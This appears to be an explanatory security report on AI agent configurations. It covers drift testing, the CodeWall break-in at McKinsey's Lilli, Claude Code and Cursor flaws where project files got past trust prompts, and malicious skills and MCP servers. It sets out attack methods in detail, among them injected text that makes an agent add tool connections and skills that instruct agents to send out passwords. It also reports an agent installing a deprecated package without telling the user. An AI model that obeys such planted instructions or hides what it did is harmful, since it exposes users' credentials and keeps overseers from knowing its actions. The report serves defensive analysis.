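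Pinning an exact version reduces this risk, but the vendor can still alter the software or hardware that runs it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect such changes. The method repeatedly sends a model a single letter and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. These fluctuate a little, but a lasting shift means something has changed. The team checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs call a model, every hour for more than four months. At six of the providers, it found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But many services don't return these probabilities, and a shift isn't enough to tell whether the change matters for refunds.

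### Tests before and during release

Anthropic's line-by-line testing is a form of ablation, the method xAI used to trace Grok's July failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the tester must keep everything else fixed and that components interact. If two lines of a prompt both tell the agent to ask for a photograph, removing just one changes nothing, so a tester might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

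Removing a line also shortens the text, which can itself change an agent's behaviour. *VibeMemBench* (2026) used ablation to test whether instruction-like lines in a coding agent's stored records were harming its work. Deleting those lines produced an average of 0.60 more successful runs per four-run test, but deleting the same number of other lines at random produced 0.48 more. Without the random comparison, the researchers might have blamed the instructions for harm that came mostly from length.

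A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that an operator runs on each new version to check that what used to work still does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including core tasks and past failures, and rerunning the suite whenever the model, the prompt templates or, in a major update, the underlying documents change. The shop should therefore rerun its suite when the web editor rewrites the returns page. *Chronicle* (2026) describes how to turn a recorded failure into a repeatable test by replaying most of the recorded steps and running new code only at chosen ones. This works well for faults in the code around the model, but if the model's responses are replayed too, the test can't show how a new prompt would change them.

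An average score for the whole suite can hide changes that cancel out, such as a new prompt handling damaged goods better and late deliveries worse. *CASPER* (2026) therefore looks for regressions within slices, or groups of related cases. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests on which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. The shop could run 500 old requests through both prompts and read every case in which only one version paid. This comparison would miss a refund of the wrong amount, since both versions would have paid. The shop should also run the old prompt twice, because the same prompt can produce different outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed at rates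 of 2.8% and 7.0%.

Operators can continue testing during release. A soak period keeps a change in limited use for a set time, often among staff, so that slow or occasional problems have time to appear. A gradual rollout gives the new version to a small share of customers first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Both limit the number of people a bad change can harm, but they also delay good changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes similar gates for model updates, which would block a new model until it meets the operator's standards. Such a gate requires a pinned version, because a vendor that points an alias at a new model puts that model into use before the operator can test it.

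### How many trials a three-point drop takes

Anthropic hasn't said how many tasks were in the evaluation that showed the 3% drop, but a calculation shows why weeks of testing could miss one. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks, and an edit lowers this to 67%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the 5% level). With a formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out, the number of independent trials per version is:

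n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / (0.70 − 0.67)² ≈ 3,760

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many trials. With 100 trials per version, the operator could reliably detect only drops of about 19 points or more.

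Running the same tasks under both versions reduces the number of tasks needed, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that this paired design reduced the number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, depending on how closely the two models' results matched. The median reduction would bring 3,760 tasks down to about 1,750, each run twice.

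McNemar's test is the usual paired test for pass-or-fail results. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare prompt variants on the same 164 programming problems. The test counts only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 610 succeed under both prompts, 240 fail under both, 90 succeed only under the old prompt and 60 succeed only under the new one. The success rate is then 70% under the old prompt and 67% under the new one. An operator who treated the two sets of results as separate samples could attribute the drop to chance. McNemar's statistic is (90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 6, which is above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so the paired test detects the drop.

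Testing many lines also produces false alarms. If twenty harmless lines are each tested at the 5% level, one will be flagged on average. Anthropic found its drop in one of several evaluations, so chance could have contributed, although finding it in two models makes that less likely.

A gradual rollout also needs many conversations. If the shop has 2,000 refund conversations a day and gives the new prompt to 5% of them, detecting the same three-point drop would take about 20 days.

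### Faults that appear only in rare conditions

More trials don't help if the tests never create the condition that triggers a fault. The caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so an evaluation that ran tasks without a pause would have missed it. The change itself refers to an hour's pause, so a better test would include sessions that resume after one.

Even tests that sample real use need many trials to find rare faults. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew similar complaints in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches developers use to turn on changes selectively. The team found no single large cause, and its evaluations found no problem with two months of prompt changes. It did find a bug that made the agent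 switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At a rate of 0.25%, a tester would need about 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and would then have to notice the fault.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer Fitch writes that the investigation also missed a fault. A security change released on 1 October 2025 could make programs started by Codex run with different environment settings from those in the user's command line. Fitch writes that this happened only in release builds and on some computers, without an obvious error message. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release.

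Someone who tampers with an agent can choose which condition triggers the fault, whereas in an accident this is left to chance. If altered code adds an instruction only for one customer, the model receives the same text as before for everyone else. Behaviour tests that leave out that customer would give the same results as before, and so would the probability checks that Chauvin and colleagues developed. Somebody would then have to inspect the code, or the text it assembles for that customer, to find the alteration.

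## How can an intruder rewrite an agent's instructions or permissions?

To tamper with an agent, an intruder needs write access to the place where the operator stores the agent's configuration, which may be a database, a code repository or an employee's computer. Attackers can also publish a malicious skill and wait for someone to install it, but they may not need to if the operator's own systems have a flaw.

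### The break-in at McKinsey

Lilli is an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff and launched in 2023. About 40,000 people can use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by CodeWall, a security start-up, broke into Lilli. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no login but could read and write the platform's entire live database within two hours. It got in because part of Lilli accepted requests from anyone on the internet and passed some of the text in those requests to the database as a command.

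The same database held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with one command, but doesn't say that it changed any itself. It also reports finding 95 prompt and model configurations, covering 12 types of model. The Stack quotes a security director at another company who took this to mean 95 writable prompts. But CodeWall lists the configurations among things its agent found beyond the database, so some may have been readable but not writable.

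CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day, by CodeWall's account, McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the platform's technical documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. On 11 March, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) said that the firm had fixed the flaw within hours. It added that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention prompts or write access. An intruder could rewrite a prompt without opening any client files, so the statement doesn't establish whether anyone rewrote one.

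CodeWall also offers little evidence for its claim that 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files were accessible. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, security analyst Edward Kiledjian found the flaw credible but objected that CodeWall had published no screenshots or other proof. He also couldn't tell whether the figures counted records the agent had retrieved or only records it could have reached. The agent may have retrieved far fewer files than CodeWall counted. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk", although their names were exposed.

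CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it gains from a dramatic story. Its founder and only employee, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended his post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, he is less likely to have made a major error about where the prompts were stored. But McKinsey has not publicly confirmed any of the figures. *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026* (Choda, 2026), a case review updated that September, found no independent verification of them and no report of malicious use. The flaw was probably serious enough to let an outsider rewrite Lilli's prompts, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

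### When a prompt is a row in a database

A change to a prompt in source code normally goes live through a recorded release, often after review and tests, but a change to one stored in a database can skip all of these steps. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo argues that the case differed from an ordinary break-in because a write to the database could change the model's behaviour without a code release. D'Angelo is a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

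A command sent straight to the database skips any approvals and version numbers a company has built into the screen where its staff edit prompts, because those checks are part of the application. Lilli's search feature had to save users' queries, so the application's database account needed permission to write. Choda explains that the intruding commands ran with that account's permissions, which also covered the prompts. The database therefore handled them as commands from Lilli and had little basis for refusing them.

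CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because it depends on what the company records. Neither the release history nor a version history that only the editing screen updates would show the change. The web server's log would probably show a request, though often without its full contents. A database can also keep an audit log of every write, which would show the altered text, the time and the application's account, but not the person who made the change. The company may have switched that log off or deleted the old entries. Even then, a backup made before the change would still contain the original prompt.

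CodeWall's claim therefore holds for the records that a software team would check first, but not for databases in general. Neither CodeWall nor McKinsey has said which of these records Lilli kept. McKinsey's reply that it found no evidence also depends on those records, because investigators can find only what was logged. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, which is a long period for any log to cover.

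Backups and comparisons can also miss a short-lived change. Suppose the refund shop keeps its prompt in the same database as its orders. At two in the morning, an intruder deletes the rule about photographs, collects refunds for two hours and then restores it. In the morning, the prompt and its hash match the approved version. Only a record of the writes, or of the text the model received overnight, would show what happened. If the 100-dollar limit is also in that database, the intruder could have raised it with the same access. If the limit is in a separate policy engine with its own login, that access would have allowed only refunds of 100 dollars or less.

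### Why a project file carries authority

Intruders can also reach a coding agent through the project it is working on, because the agent reads part of its configuration from there. Claude Code looks for a settings file in the project folder, so that everyone on a team gets the same permissions, hooks and tool connections. If this shared file conflicts with a developer's own general settings, the shared file normally takes precedence, according to Anthropic's documentation.

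Anyone who can commit to the repository may therefore be able to reconfigure the agent on every colleague's computer. A stranger can attempt the same thing by publishing a project for others to download. The programs that a configuration file starts run with the developer's access, which often extends to source code and cloud passwords. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) note in *Caught in the Hook* that developers tend to see these files as information about a project, so they review them less closely than code.

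The main safeguard is a trust prompt, which asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. In each of the flaws below, a project file took effect without a proper answer to this or a similar prompt. The vendors have patched all of them. A CVE number is the public identifier of a software flaw.

| Flaw | What the file controlled | How trust worked | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
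| Claude Code hooks (no CVE number) | Commands that run automatically at set moments | One vague question covered them all | A clearer warning |
| CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code | Tool connections, and whether they counted as approved | Programs could start before the user answered | Connections wait for approval |
| CVE-2026-21852, Claude Code | The address to which the agent sends its requests | Requests went out before the user answered | Nothing goes out until the user accepts |
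| CVE-2026-33068, Claude Code | The permission mode at the start of a session | The file could suppress the question | The file can no longer suppress it |
| CVE-2025-54136, Cursor | The command behind a tool connection | One approval covered all later versions | Any edit needs a new approval |

Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, began with the hooks. They had read in the trust prompt that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected a second prompt before a hook ran, but none appeared. In August 2025 Anthropic released a fix that gave users more information about the risk, but hooks could still run once a user had accepted the risk.

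CVE-2025-59536 was worse because the project could supply both a program and the approval to run it. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that project code could run before the user accepted the trust prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September.

A project could exploit CVE-2026-21852 without starting a program. Claude Code sends the user's API key, the secret that identifies the account, with each request, so a project file that changed the address for those requests could expose the key. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also give access to files that a whole team had stored with Anthropic. Since December 2025, Claude Code has sent no requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security firm Adversa AI, instead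 describes the fix as stopping project files from setting the address at all. That would protect users who trust a folder by mistake, but Donenfeld and Vanunu describe only the change in timing.

The patch for the Claude Code vulnerability in MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) left part of the problem in place. Before version 2.1.53, a project file could suppress the trust prompt by requesting the mode that skips permission checks. That version fixed the suppression, but according to Anthropic's documentation, project files could still turn the mode on until version 2.1.257, though Adversa AI reports that a separate warning appeared first.

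### Approving once or approving every change

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor, an AI code editor, required users to approve a tool connection only once and tied that approval to the connection's name. If someone later changed the command behind that name, Cursor ran the new command without further approval. To exploit this flaw, an attacker needed write access to a shared repository or to the user's own machine, according to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), which recorded no known exploitation at the time.

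Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the problem, but the researchers' tests showed that any edit, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request.

Other vendors have refused to ask for approval again when project settings change. In February 2026, the security firm Mindgard reported that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all loaded changed settings without asking again once the user had trusted the folder. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* says that all three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic said that trusting a folder means trusting its future contents, and that teams should catch bad changes through code review. OpenAI added that repeated questions cause approval fatigue, in which people click yes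 without reading. Google said the behaviour was intended.

Mindgard objects that the prompt doesn't tell users they are approving future changes by people who may not have joined the project yet. It also doubts that a reviewer would notice one altered word in a settings file among forty changed files. It argues that asking users again when these settings change would cause little fatigue, because the settings rarely change. This is plausible, but Mindgard doesn't measure how often they change. Microsoft's VS Code editor already asks again when a tool connection changes, so the practice is at least workable.

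Anthropic's argument is strongest for a company repository where a second person reviews every change and knows which files can start programs. It is much weaker for a public project, whose users often don't know who reviews the changes, or whether anyone does. Adversa AI found that users may learn little even from the first approval prompt. Gemini CLI's prompt listed the tool connections that were about to start, while Claude Code's had stopped mentioning them. When Claude Code runs unattended, for example to check proposed code changes, no prompt appears. Anthropic declined Adversa's report too, arguing that a user who accepts the trust prompt consents to the project's whole configuration.

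Mindgard proposes storing a hash of the settings, and of any scripts they refer to, when the user approves them. At the start of each session, the agent would compute the hashes again and, if any differed, show what had changed and who had changed it. Without those details, a request to trust the folder again would teach users to click yes. But the hashes cover only local files, so they would not reveal a change to an unpinned package or a supplier's server.

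### From one session to every session

A prompt injection can cause the same bad action as tampering, but its effect often ends with the session. If an intruder puts the same hostile words into the system prompt, they apply to every customer until someone removes them. To clean up after an injection, the shop can end the session and review what the agent did in it, but tampering also requires it to restore the configuration, find out how the intruder got in, and check every refund since the change.

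An injection can make a lasting change if the agent can write to its own configuration. Another flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, allowed this. SecurityWeek reported that Cursor didn't require the user's approval before creating a file that declares tool connections, so hostile text that the agent read during one task could lead it to add a connection the attacker chose. The attacker didn't need an account or write access to a repository, because the agent already had permission to write the file.

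### Limiting who can write, and keeping a record

Separate write credentials would have reduced the damage at McKinsey most directly. Choda recommends giving each service only the database permissions it needs and using a separate account for editing prompts. With that setup, Lilli's search feature could have saved queries but could not have changed prompts, even with the flaw. CodeWall's agent might still have read the chat messages, and separate credentials would not stop someone who stole the login of an employee who edits prompts.

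Operators can go further and make the configuration read-only while the agent runs. The shop could include its prompt in each release and give the running program no means of changing it, so an injected instruction couldn't rewrite it either. Withdrawing a bad prompt would then be slower, because it would take a new release. To reduce the delay, an operator could let staff switch quickly between versions that have already passed review, but not write new ones.

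On developers' computers, Claude Code's managed settings serve a similar purpose. An organisation sets them centrally, and Anthropic's documentation says that user and project files cannot override them, except that a few security options keep a stricter value set elsewhere. Adversa AI advises using managed settings to stop projects from approving their own tool connections. But an intruder who took over the administrator's console could loosen the rules for the whole organisation at once.

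Files that have to stay editable can require fresh approval after each change. The shop's program, for example, could compare the prompt's hash with the last approved hash at the start of each conversation and fall back to the approved text if they differ. The approved hash has to be stored where the application can't write, or an intruder could replace both the prompt and the hash. A signature would also work if the application couldn't access the signing key.

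The remaining defence is a change log that the application cannot edit. The database can send a copy of every write to a separate system, where the application's account has no permission to alter or delete anything. Each entry should include both the old and new text, so that staff can see what the agent was told at any time. Choda also recommends an alert whenever someone edits a prompt directly in the database, so the shop would have learned of the two o'clock edit while the refunds were still going out.

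Claude Code can do something similar for settings files by running an organisation's own script whenever it detects a change to one. But the hook that runs the script is defined in a settings file, so an intruder who can edit that file may be able to remove the hook. According to Anthropic's documentation, the script also doesn't run for managed settings that arrive from the administrator's console. Those changes can affect every machine in the organisation, and to record them the organisation would need a log at the console.

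## How risky are the skills, plugins and permission settings in use?

Suppose the refund shop wants its agent to judge photographs of damaged goods. An employee finds a skill for this on a public marketplace and copies its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The skill's text now directs the agent, and its scripts run with whatever access the agent already has. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, note that the user doesn't have to approve anything beyond the copy itself to install a skill.

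Plugins and MCP servers are just as easy to install. A plugin can bundle skills, hooks and tool connections, so one installation may change several parts of the configuration. Adding an MCP server may take only a line in a settings file, which tells a package runner to fetch the server from a public registry and start it. The number of available skills has also grown quickly. Pandey and colleagues cite crawls of one marketplace that found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later.

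Sometimes the agent chooses which component to install. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Glow reviewed sessions where a coding agent installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In one session, the agent received a registry notice that the package was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user. Glow looked only at sessions involving abandoned servers, so the 98% doesn't show how often agents choose one.

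### How a component changes after approval

The shop's employee could read every line of the photograph skill, find nothing wrong and still be running something harmful a month later, for example if the skill's author rewrote it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, describes a campaign that the security firm Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers cloned existing skills under similar names and kept the clones harmless while downloads accumulated. They then added instructions for agents to collect passwords and keys and send them out.

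A trustworthy developer's repository can also become unsafe if an attacker gains access to the account. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign in which an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to push malicious files to 20 real developers' repositories.

A skill's dependencies can change without any action by its author. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 marketplace listings that declared a dependency (99%) left at least one without a fixed version. In 75 listings, a dependency came from a host that a stranger might be able to take over.

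Components can also become more dangerous when they stop being updated. Glow found four high-severity flaws in the abandoned MCP servers. Zorz writes that when Glow reported the worst one, the maintainers replied that the server had been archived since May 2025 and would get no fix. Pinning would keep an operator on that flawed version, so someone has to review each pin periodically.

### What published setups declare

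Most companies don't publish their agent configurations, but many developers do. Kapner and colleagues, most of whom work at Red Hat, looked for risky declarations in public GitHub repositories. They found 9,295 candidates through topic labels, mentions of configuration files, plugin marketplaces and thirty curated lists. After removing duplicates, failed scans and repositories with too few agent components, they had 3,171. Of these, 2,660 were assembled setups with at least two kinds of component. The other 511 were collections, which held at least five skills and little else.

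The table gives the three security exposures they counted in the setups.

| Declaration | Setups | Share of all 2,660 setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of 1,063 with MCP configuration |
| Broad permission to execute commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 with hooks or settings |
| Skill that pre-approves broad tool use | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 with skills |
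| Any of the three | 409 | 15.4% | Not applicable |

The last column is more useful to an operator who already uses these components, because it leaves out setups that don't have them. Among setups with MCP servers, about one in four left one unpinned. The collections score zero on the first two rows because by definition they contain no MCP or settings files, so those zeros don't measure their safety.

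A broad execution permission might let an agent run any Python program without asking. A Python program can do most things its user can do, so the rule allows far more than its wording suggests. A skill's pre-approval is narrower in Claude Code, where it lasts until the user's next message and the operator's own ask and deny rules still apply. Other agents may treat the same pre-approval line differently.

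The team checked its scanner with a second program that downloaded the flagged repositories at the same commits and reapplied the rules. It confirmed 8,435 of 8,549 findings across the rules it tested. A language model labeled disputed cases and those that depended on context, such as an unpinned package in a test example. One author then reviewed the results by hand and agreed with 93.3% of the final labels overall, but only 70.7% of those the model had assigned.

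Even so, both programs handled one permission rule incorrectly. The command "find" searches for files, but one of its options can run another program on whatever it finds, so the scanner treated blanket permission for "find" as permission to execute anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, a wildcard rule for "find" doesn't automatically approve the forms that run programs or delete files. The second program contained the same mistake and therefore confirmed the false findings. Correcting it removed 62 findings and lowered the share of setups with any reported problem before the contextual review, including formatting faults, from 18.9% to 18.3%.

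The correction was small, but it shows that agreement between two programs proves little when the same team wrote both. A company reviewing its own permission files can make the same mistake if its reviewers know what a command does but not how their version of the agent interprets the rule.

### Why a declaration isn't a breach

An unpinned package can harm the shop only if somebody publishes a malicious version, the shop's program fetches it, and the surrounding permissions let it do damage. The program doesn't necessarily fetch the package every time it starts, because a package runner may reuse a copy already on the machine. Kapner and colleagues found the risky text in the files and read the vendors' documentation to learn what it would do, but they didn't measure what happened in any deployment.

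Some of the broad permissions may also be deliberate. A developer who runs an agent on an isolated machine with no passwords might reasonably let the agent execute anything, and the repository wouldn't show that the machine was isolated. So the 15.4% is the share of setups that somebody should review, not the share that attackers could break into. It also counts a setup with one user the same as a setup with thousands. The true share of risky setups could also be higher, since nobody checked how many problems the scanner missed.

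### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Studies of skills report larger percentages, partly because they define the problem more broadly. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, analysed the 31,132 left after filtering, and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of those. Their definition of "vulnerability" covers malicious code, careless code and any pattern that could enable harm, and they say their method can't reliably tell these apart.

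Under this definition, an unpinned dependency is enough to make a skill vulnerable, although Liu and colleagues give it their lowest severity rating. Unpinned dependencies are also the most common exposure in the setups that Kapner and colleagues studied. The two headline rates, 26.1% and 15.4%, are not directly comparable, because the first comes from checking individual skills for 14 patterns and the second from checking whole repositories for three, and a repository may hold dozens of skills.

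Liu and colleagues tested their detector on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of all the vulnerable ones. These errors nearly cancel out:

26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%

That is within the range of 23% to 30% that the researchers give after allowing for variation between runs.

They also report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns, which they say strongly suggest malicious intent. But one of those patterns is downloading a script from the web and running it, which many legitimate installers do, so the 5.2% is not a count of malicious skills. The figure could also understate how common these patterns were among all published skills, because 7,353 of the skills came from repositories that no longer existed, and malicious skills are more likely to disappear.

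Several studies from 2026 tried to count malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a snapshot of listings from two marketplaces and confirmed malicious skills by their behaviour. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed cases by hand on the ClawHub marketplace, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected samples from ClawHub repositories to test detectors. Pandey and colleagues scanned listings from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skillsmp.

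| Study | Skills examined | Malicious skills | How to read the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Confirmed by behaviour |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | A historical copy of ClawHub | 76 | Includes republished copies; many flagged skills never got a manual review |
| *MalSkillBench* | ClawHub repositories | 703 | A collection of samples, so it gives no rate |
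| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 206 (3.3%) | A model's score passed a threshold; another 132 were "suspicious" |

The two rates in the table differ by a factor of about twenty, and much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. According to Pandey and colleagues, the larger study ran only the 4,287 skills that an earlier check had flagged as suspicious, so it would have missed any harmful skill that looked innocent to that check. Their own count relies on a model's verdicts, and they had not finished the human review that would show how many were wrong. They also left out the most popular skills and the ones that nobody used.

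Security tools also account for some of the difference. About a third of the listings in which Pandey and colleagues saw any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which a professional tester might install on purpose. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), human reviewers upheld 83% of a detector's decided cases excluding such tools and 89% including them.

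Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. Pandey and colleagues read 140 skills with benign verdicts in full and found no threats. A sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 2.1%, or roughly 125 of the 5,971 listings with benign verdicts. Overall, researchers have confirmed malice in well under 1% of skills and suspect it in a few per cent.

Many of these skills share an attacker or a method. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the activity it observed to one actor. In *MalSkillBench*, 607 of the 703 samples used the same method, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install. A marketplace that identified a few prolific groups could remove much of the known malware, although *MalSkillBench* warns that such samples leave most possible forms of attack untested.

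Honest skills that can do a great deal outnumber the malicious ones. Pandey and colleagues judged 1,306 listings benign but rated their exposure high or critical, meaning that the skills' abilities could do a lot of damage. Half of the listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands, and 13% could reach credentials. Skill authors can list the tools that a skill pre-approves, but only 770 of 6,061 readable listings did so, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. If the shop installed a well-meant photograph skill with a script that reads stored passwords, a later prompt injection could use that script to get them.

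### What attackers gained in autumn 2026

Three incidents show how attackers have exploited outside components and how hard it is to count their victims.

On 29 October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the extension marketplace of Cursor, the AI code editor, where they stayed for about eleven hours. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for it. The attacker used that key to copy records of old coding sessions, a few of which still contained credentials. With those credentials, the attacker got into some of Cursor's internal tools and obtained another credential that allowed changes to the marketplace's cache, the stored copies of extensions that it serves.

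Anthropic hadn't published the altered copies, and they never appeared in Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, so an operator who inspected the extension there would have found nothing wrong. Pinning one of the two affected version numbers would have helped only if the installer also compared the file with a trusted hash.

Cursor says that at most 5,000 users may have received the malicious version. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, that version sent the attacker details of each computer, including the username, the public internet address and the names of environment variables, though apparently not their values. It also tried to open a route for remote login, but this failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights and the code contained errors. The attacker got more from Cursor itself, including archived source code, customer support emails and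 credentials that some customers had sent to the support team. Nearly all of this information comes from Cursor's own account, though it brought in outside forensics experts.

Fake MCP servers that posed as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges made money. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports findings about them by the security firm Apiiro. A user had to download a server from GitHub and connect it to an agent. In Apiiro's test, the malware started when the agent launched the server, before any tool call, so requiring approval for each call would not have stopped it from starting.

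One part of the malware detected when a user copied a cryptocurrency address and replaced it with one of the attackers' own. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices. Victims' losses may differ from this amount, and Apiiro did not publish the number of victims. Apiiro also links the operation to an earlier campaign, so the fake servers may not account for all the money.

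In the third incident, which the security firm AIR Security named TrojanPony, an attacker began publishing "improved" copies of popular Claude Code skills in July 2026. The copies installed a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that the copies kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect them.

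AIR Security counted 487 affected repositories on 26 November, of which 413 were forks (copies of a repository made under other GitHub accounts). Another 51 involved a fake version of a video game, 20 were the hijacked developers' repositories, and three were fraudulent desktop apps. The total is therefore not a count of malicious skills, and none of these figures shows how many computers the malware infected.

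Download counts are an even less reliable guide to the number of victims. TechRadar reports 1.7 million installs for one family of skills in the Zenity campaign, but that total can include the same user more than once, and Zenity couldn't say how many people the attack had harmed. Some of the installs may also date from when the skills were still harmless. The abandoned MCP packages in Glow's count have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, but a build system that reinstalls a package every night adds a download each time. Glow had not seen anyone exploit the flaws.

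Zenity, Glow, Apiiro and AIR Security all have a commercial interest in the threats they describe. This doesn't make their technical findings wrong, and they are often the first to publish an attack. But they can count downloads and repositories more easily than infected computers, and those counts are also larger. The paper *Beyond Maliciousness* has industry ties too, since three of its five authors work for Metano Labs. The company keeps its scanner's prompts and scoring rules private, so outsiders can't fully repeat the paper's measurement.

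### What marketplaces check

Marketplaces check skills differently. According to documentation that Pandey and colleagues cite, skillsmp runs an automated security scan when a user installs a skill, while ClawHub describes no mandatory review before publication. The researchers didn't test either process. They found signs of a threat in 6.6% of skillsmp's listings and 3.6% of ClawHub's, but these rates can't show whether scanning works because the two marketplaces were sampled differently. ClawHub's rate had been 6.3% before the researchers added more of its listings.

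The registry skills.sh displays the results of independent security audits. ThreatRoundup reports that on 26 November it still listed one of the TrojanPony skills and showed "PASS" for all three audits. According to IT之家, VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, had never received the malicious files. An audit that looked for known malware would have found no match.

In June 2026, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* reported that its detector had flagged none of 2,512 skills from skills.sh. Zenity's findings about the same registry came out two months later. The detector may have missed malicious skills, its sample may not have included them, or the attackers may not yet have altered the skills. A marketplace that scans a skill only when it first appears would pass a clone that turns malicious later, so it has to scan every new version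 and any outside code the skill downloads.

Users who can't judge the code may rely on popularity, which attackers can fake. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the fake MCP repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked as if somebody had created them in a batch. One of those repositories came up first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. Even without fraud, popularity is a poor guide to intent. On skillsmp, Pandey and colleagues found threat signals in 5.8% of listings in the lowest band of star ratings and 6.6% in the highest.

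Marketplaces respond when researchers report malicious skills. Platforms removed all 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* identified, and Vercel and Microsoft removed those that Zenity found. After its own incident, Cursor checked every other extension and rebuilt its marketplace. But removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete it from the computers where people installed it, and may not remove its forks. AIR Security counted 413 surviving forks of TrojanPony after the account that started it was gone. Marketplaces also have no control over servers that users download directly from GitHub.

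Much of the checking therefore falls to the operator. The shop could keep its own copy of the photograph skill, pin the versions of everything the skill depends on, and have someone review the changes before accepting an update. Kapner and colleagues recommend pinning and narrower permissions, though they haven't tested how well either works. The shop could also run the skill in a separate process with no payment credential, since judging a photograph of a cracked kettle doesn't require the ability to issue a refund.

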